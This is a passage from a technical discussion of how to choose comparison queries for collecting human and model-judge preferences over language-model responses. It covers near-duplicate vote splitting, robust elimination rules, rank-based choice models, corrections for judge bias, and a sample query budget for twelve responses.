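| Worst case over a range of logits | Unusable for near-duplicates | Every logit satisfies IIA |
| Worst case over all rankings that fit the data | Usable with changes | It can represent near-duplicates, but needs a new objective |
| Pessimism about options with little data | Usable with changes | It suits the final choice; queries should seek out such options |
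| Allowing for a few outliers | Usable with changes | It may help with careless raters, but not with near-duplicates |
| Counting purchases until a customer leaves | Unusable | Raters seldom leave, and the counts rely on IIA |
| Splitting a pick from a large menu into pairwise wins | Unusable with near-duplicates | The majority's picks are still divided |
| Asking about the best set to offer | Usable only for personalisation | The rater who answers isn't the only user |
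| Binary-code menus | Usable with changes | Twelve responses need menus of about six, which suits model judges better than people |
| Withdrawing one suspected near-duplicate | Usable | Menus of three are enough |
| Random queries with recorded probabilities | Usable | The developer's software assigns the menus |

### A worst case without revenue

For a developer, the worst case should concern the decision made after all the answers are in. Suppose the developer must finally choose one response $y$ from a fixed pool. A reasonable measure of the error is how badly $y$ loses to its strongest opponent:

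$$L_P(y)=\max_{z\ne y}\big[P(z\mid\{y,z\})-P(y\mid\{y,z\})\big],$$

or zero if no response beats $y$. If raters prefer A to B at 60:40, choosing B has a loss of 0.2. Choosing the wrong one of two near-duplicates costs almost nothing, so a plan based on this measure doesn't waste queries on telling them apart.

Let $n(S)$ be the number of queries with menu $S$, $c(S)$ the cost of one such query, $B$ the budget, and $\hat y(D)$ the response that the developer chooses after seeing the answers $D$. The counterpart of the robust assortment problem is then

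$$\min_{n,\,\hat y}\;\max_{P\in\mathcal U}\;\mathbb E_{D}\big[L_P(\hat y(D))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_S c(S)\,n(S)\le B.$$

The menus affect the loss only through the answers they produce.

Suppose A and A′ are near-duplicates, B is a rival, and two choice models are plausible. In the first, 60% of raters like A and A′ equally and prefer both to B, while the other 40% prefer B. In the second, raters follow a logit model fitted to the first model's choices from all three responses, so they choose B over A 57% of the time. Both models predict the same choices from the menu of three, so even a million queries with that menu could not distinguish them. With only those queries, the safer final choice is A, which has a worst-case loss of 0.14. If the developer instead shows the pair {A, B} 100 times and chooses the winner, the worst-case expected loss falls to about 0.01.

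Solving the general problem is much harder. Twelve responses allow 4,083 possible menus and 479 million rankings, so a developer would have to restrict both the menus and the set of plausible models.

### The closest existing method

*Robust Learning of Consumer Preferences* (Feng, Caldentey and Ryan, 2022) studies a company that wants to find the most preferred product with as few answers as possible. The company shows sets of products to one customer after another and asks each for a favourite. The objective doesn't include revenue, and the customers' choices don't have to follow a logit model.

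The method assumes that one strict ranking fits every menu. Yang and Feng (2023), in *Learning to Select and Rank from Choice-Based Feedback*, restate this condition with a known number $p$ between 0 and 1. If product $j$ ranks above product $i$, then on every menu that contains both,

$$P(i\mid S)\le p\,P(j\mid S).$$

With $p=2/3$, for example, no pair can be closer than 60:40. A logit qualifies if its scores are far enough apart.

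Roughly speaking, the display rule of Feng and colleagues switches at random between showing all the products and showing just two. The full display gives some information about every product, while a pair gives the most precise information about two. They prove that the rule is worst-case optimal as the permitted error probability $\delta$ approaches zero, meaning that no other rule that meets the error target needs fewer answers on average, to leading order, for the hardest customers in the family.

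Yang and Feng developed a simpler rule, Nested Elimination, that runs up to a thousand times faster. It starts with all $K$ products and counts how often customers pick each one. Let $W_i$ be the count for the product in $i$th place. The rule keeps only the top $k$ products once

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}W_i-k\,W_{k+1}\ge M,\qquad M=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)+\ln(2^{K-1}-1)}{\ln(1/p)}.$$

The rule keeps the old counts, shows the remaining products to the next customers, and stops when only one is left. With two responses, $p=2/3$ and a 5% error limit, it stops when one response leads by eight picks. If raters split 60:40, this takes about 37 answers.

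Large menus look very efficient in this theory. In its hardest case, each product gets $p$ times as many picks as the one ranked just above it on the menu. If picks arrive at their average rates, finding the best of twelve responses takes about $6.1M$ answers, compared with $5M$ for two, although $M$ is larger with twelve.

This efficiency depends on the assumption, though. On a menu of twelve with $p=2/3$, each response must get at most two thirds of the picks of the one above it, so the last can get at most 1/86 as many as the first. Yet raters shown only those two responses could split 60:40. For the assumption to hold in that case, raters would have to become far more decisive when they see more responses, but near-duplicates tend to reduce a favourite's lead.

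### Why a mixed population fails the test

A mixed population with near-duplicates breaks the assumption in two ways. First, no single ranking fits every menu. In the example with A, A′ and B, most raters choose A over B when shown only those two, so A must rank higher, but when shown all three, 40% choose B and 30% choose A, so B must rank higher. Second, the near-duplicates tie with each other, and the assumption forbids ties. If they split 51:49 instead, the choice between them would hardly matter, but the developer would need $p=0.96$ to settle it, which makes $M$ about ten times as large as with $p=2/3$.

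Nested Elimination might still find a good response, but its guarantee no longer applies. Suppose $M=18$, which would limit the error to 0.2% if the assumption held with $p=2/3$. If the counts after 60 answers are 25 for B, 21 for A and 14 for A′, the rule drops A′, because $25+21-2\times14=18$. Raters then see only A and B and choose A 60% of the time, so B has about a 0.3% chance of finishing first. But if the near-duplicates A and A′ stay level, the counts after 180 answers could be 72 for B and 54 each for A and A′. B then leads both by 18 and wins, although most raters prefer A.

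Showing one response from each group removes this problem, but other failures remain. Suppose 40% of raters rank three very different responses in the order A, C, B, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% put C first. C beats A by 60% to 40% and B by 65% to 35%, yet C gets the fewest picks when raters see all three. A rule that starts with the full menu would tend to drop C first. The method is therefore usable if it is changed to show one response per group and to check the order on pairs before dropping any response.

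### Ranked choices in language model training

Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, bring richer choice models into AI training. Their method trains the language model directly on picks or partial rankings from menus of up to five responses, without a separate reward model. They use both the logit and a rank-based model in which

$$P(i\mid S)=\frac{\phi^{d_i}}{1+\phi+\dots+\phi^{|S|-1}},$$

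where $d_i$ is the number of responses on the menu that rank above $i$, and $\phi$ lies between 0 and 1. As *On A Mallows-type Model For (Ranked) Choices* (2022) notes, this is the same formula as the hardest case in the theory of Feng and colleagues.

The rank-based model violates IIA, but in the wrong direction for near-duplicates. With $\phi=0.5$, raters pick the better of two responses at odds of 2:1. Adding a third response that ranks between them raises those odds to 4:1. Adding a response can never lower the odds of a better response against a worse one, so the model cannot represent a near-duplicate that takes a larger share of the favourite's picks than of a worse response's.

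The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard tests use a model judge to compare the trained model's responses with those of an older GPT-4 model.

| Training method | Feedback | AlpacaEval wins | AlpacaEval wins, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% |
| DPO | Top two of five, converted to pairs | 38.5% | 33.0% | 29.6% |
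| Logit | Top two of five | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% |
| Rank-based | Pairs | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% |
| Rank-based | Top two of five | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% |

Much of the improvement over DPO appears even when the rank-based method uses only pairs, so that part comes from the training method rather than larger menus. The improvement also nearly disappears on AlpacaEval after adjusting for length, which suggests that longer responses explain much of it. Longer rankings didn't keep improving the results, since ranking the top four of five responses gave 51.1% on AlpacaEval, less than ranking the top two. Tang and Feng suggest that raters may struggle to order the weaker responses reliably.

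This work changes only the estimator, not how queries are chosen. It also doesn't test robustness to near-duplicates, because its feedback came from a reward model. A reward model scores each response separately, so the other responses on the menu can't split its picks as they split those of a mixed group of raters.

### Choosing queries for biased judges

Du and colleagues make the queries robust, but to a different problem. Their developer has a few human labels and many cheaper ones from a model judge, whose preferences differ from people's. For a pair whose features differ by $x$, a person prefers the first response with probability $\sigma(\theta^\top x)$, and the judge with probability

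$$\sigma(\theta^\top x+a^\top w),$$

where $w$ describes features that may bias the judge and $a$ holds the strength of each bias. The developer has to learn $\theta$ without mistaking the bias for human preference.

Suppose people care about detail and the judge also favours length. If the more detailed response is always the longer one, the judge's answers can't separate the two effects. The useful information about $\theta$ is

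$$I_{\text{eff}}=A-CD^{-1}C^\top,$$

where $A$ is the information about human preferences if the bias were known, $D$ is the information about the bias, and $C$ measures how far the two overlap. With one feature of each kind, differences of one unit and evenly split answers, all three equal 0.25 per query, which leaves no useful information. If the more detailed response is the shorter one in half of the pairs, $C$ becomes zero and all 0.25 is useful.

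On Arena data with 17 judges, this design had 59% lower regret than random selection, while uncertainty sampling had almost three times the regret of random selection. However, the methods barely differed in how well they predicted held-out human choices. This design got 58.3% correct and random selection got 58.2%. Regret was measured against a reward fitted to other human votes, so the regret comparisons depend on that reward being a good target.

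The method also needs enough earlier data to learn which features bias the judge. In a simulation with 960 new judge labels and few earlier observations, it did worse than a design that ignored the bias. The two did about equally well with 960 earlier observations, and the method did better with twice as many.

The method can be used as is for pairs labelled by model judges. But it assumes that human choices follow Bradley-Terry, and its worst-case guarantee covers only values of $\theta$ and $a$ close to the estimates. It offers no protection if near-duplicate responses or mixed tastes among raters make Bradley-Terry wrong.

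### A plan for twelve responses

Suppose a prompt has twelve responses in three groups, X, Y and Z, each containing four near-duplicates. Of the 66 possible pairs, 48 contain responses from different groups and 18 contain responses from the same group. A plan with 1,000 queries could look like this.

| Part | Queries | Responses read | What it buys | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs across groups | 780 | 1,560 | Each win rate between groups, to within about 3 points | It relies on the grouping |
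| Random pairs | 130 | 260 | A check on the grouping and on any adaptive rule | About 35 fall within a group and say little about which group is best |
| Triples with two near-duplicates | 90 | 270 | A test for complete vote splitting | Half as much reading again per query, and smaller effects go unnoticed |

The first part of the plan collects 260 answers for each of the three contests between groups, spread evenly over the contest's 16 pairs. This fixed split also keeps group size from distorting the scores. If the groups had eight, two and two members, only 4 of the 36 cross-group pairs would be between the two small groups, so random selection would rarely query them. The plan would still give that contest a third of its cross-group queries. Weighting for near-duplicates makes the same correction, but only after the answers are in.

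The same answers also provide a rough check on each response. Each response appears in 130 cross-group pairs, so it would stand out if its win rate differed by more than about 12 points from that of another response in its group. For example, it could contain a factual error even though an embedding had grouped it with correct responses.

The random pairs matter more if the developer later chooses cross-group pairs adaptively. They give every pair at least a 0.2% chance of selection on each query, which makes reweighting possible, though noisy. They also provide direct comparisons within a group. Halpern and colleagues note that such comparisons usually add little new signal, so the plan includes few of them.

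Each triple contains two responses from X and one from Y. Suppose raters prefer X to Y at 60:40 in pairs. IIA predicts that Y will get 25% of the picks from the triples, while complete vote splitting predicts 40%. With 90 triples, a test at the 5% level has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even allowing for uncertainty in the pairwise win rate. Testing another combination of groups takes another 90 or so triples.

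A shift could also arise because raters behave differently with three responses than with two. The test that Bakshi and colleagues ran on model judges avoids this problem by comparing only menus of three. It needs more triples, about 400 for a perfect duplicate, so it makes sense as a follow-up if the smaller test finds a shift.

The developer should leave the triples out when fitting Bradley-Terry scores. If near-duplicates split the votes completely, adding the 90 triples to the pairs between X and Y would shrink X's fitted lead from 0.41 to about 0.25.

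The complete plan is untested, and the evidence for its parts is uneven. In simulations based on Arena votes, Bakshi and colleagues found that about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate a win rate to within 3 points. Random queries and reweighting have worked on simulated choice data. The test with triples has worked on model judges, but on PRISM's human ratings it gave a clear result for only one pair of models. The assumption that a developer can group the responses well enough beforehand is also untested.

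### Would pairs alone be enough?

The case for using only pairs is strong. Two near-duplicates never appear together with a rival, so they can't split a majority's picks. Comparing pairs takes less reading, and it also identifies the compromise response C in the earlier example, which raters pick least often from the menu of three.

Larger menus may not even save many queries. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) proves that, when raters follow a logit and report only their favourite, the minimum number of answers needed to rank $n$ responses grows like

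$$\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{n}{\delta},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted inaccuracy. Menu size doesn't appear in this bound. If raters report their top $m$ responses in order, learning can be $m$ times as fast. *Best-item Learning in Random Utility Models with Subset Choices* (2020) extends the theory to other kinds of random noise, but still requires the noise to be independent across responses, which near-duplicates violate.

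Showing raters only pairs doesn't remove every problem. Procaccia and colleagues showed that adding a copy of one response can reverse the fitted order of two others, because it changes how often each opponent appears. Balancing the pairs across groups prevents this, but only if the groups are right.

The developer also has to compare the important candidates directly, because adding other pairs does not help. Arena's ordinary scores gave the model yi-large-preview a 55% chance of beating yi-large, but it won 65% of their 229 decisive votes. In the simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, using votes against other opponents to estimate a new version's win rate against the old one left an error of about 2.5 points, however many votes there were.

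Pairs can't show how responses compete on a larger menu. A developer who wants the response that wins head-to-head contests doesn't need to know this, and well-balanced pairs are the best default for that purpose. The triples are necessary if the product will show users several responses at once, or if the training data already include picks from larger menus, such as suggested replies to customers. In those cases the developer has to know whether near-duplicates are splitting the vote.
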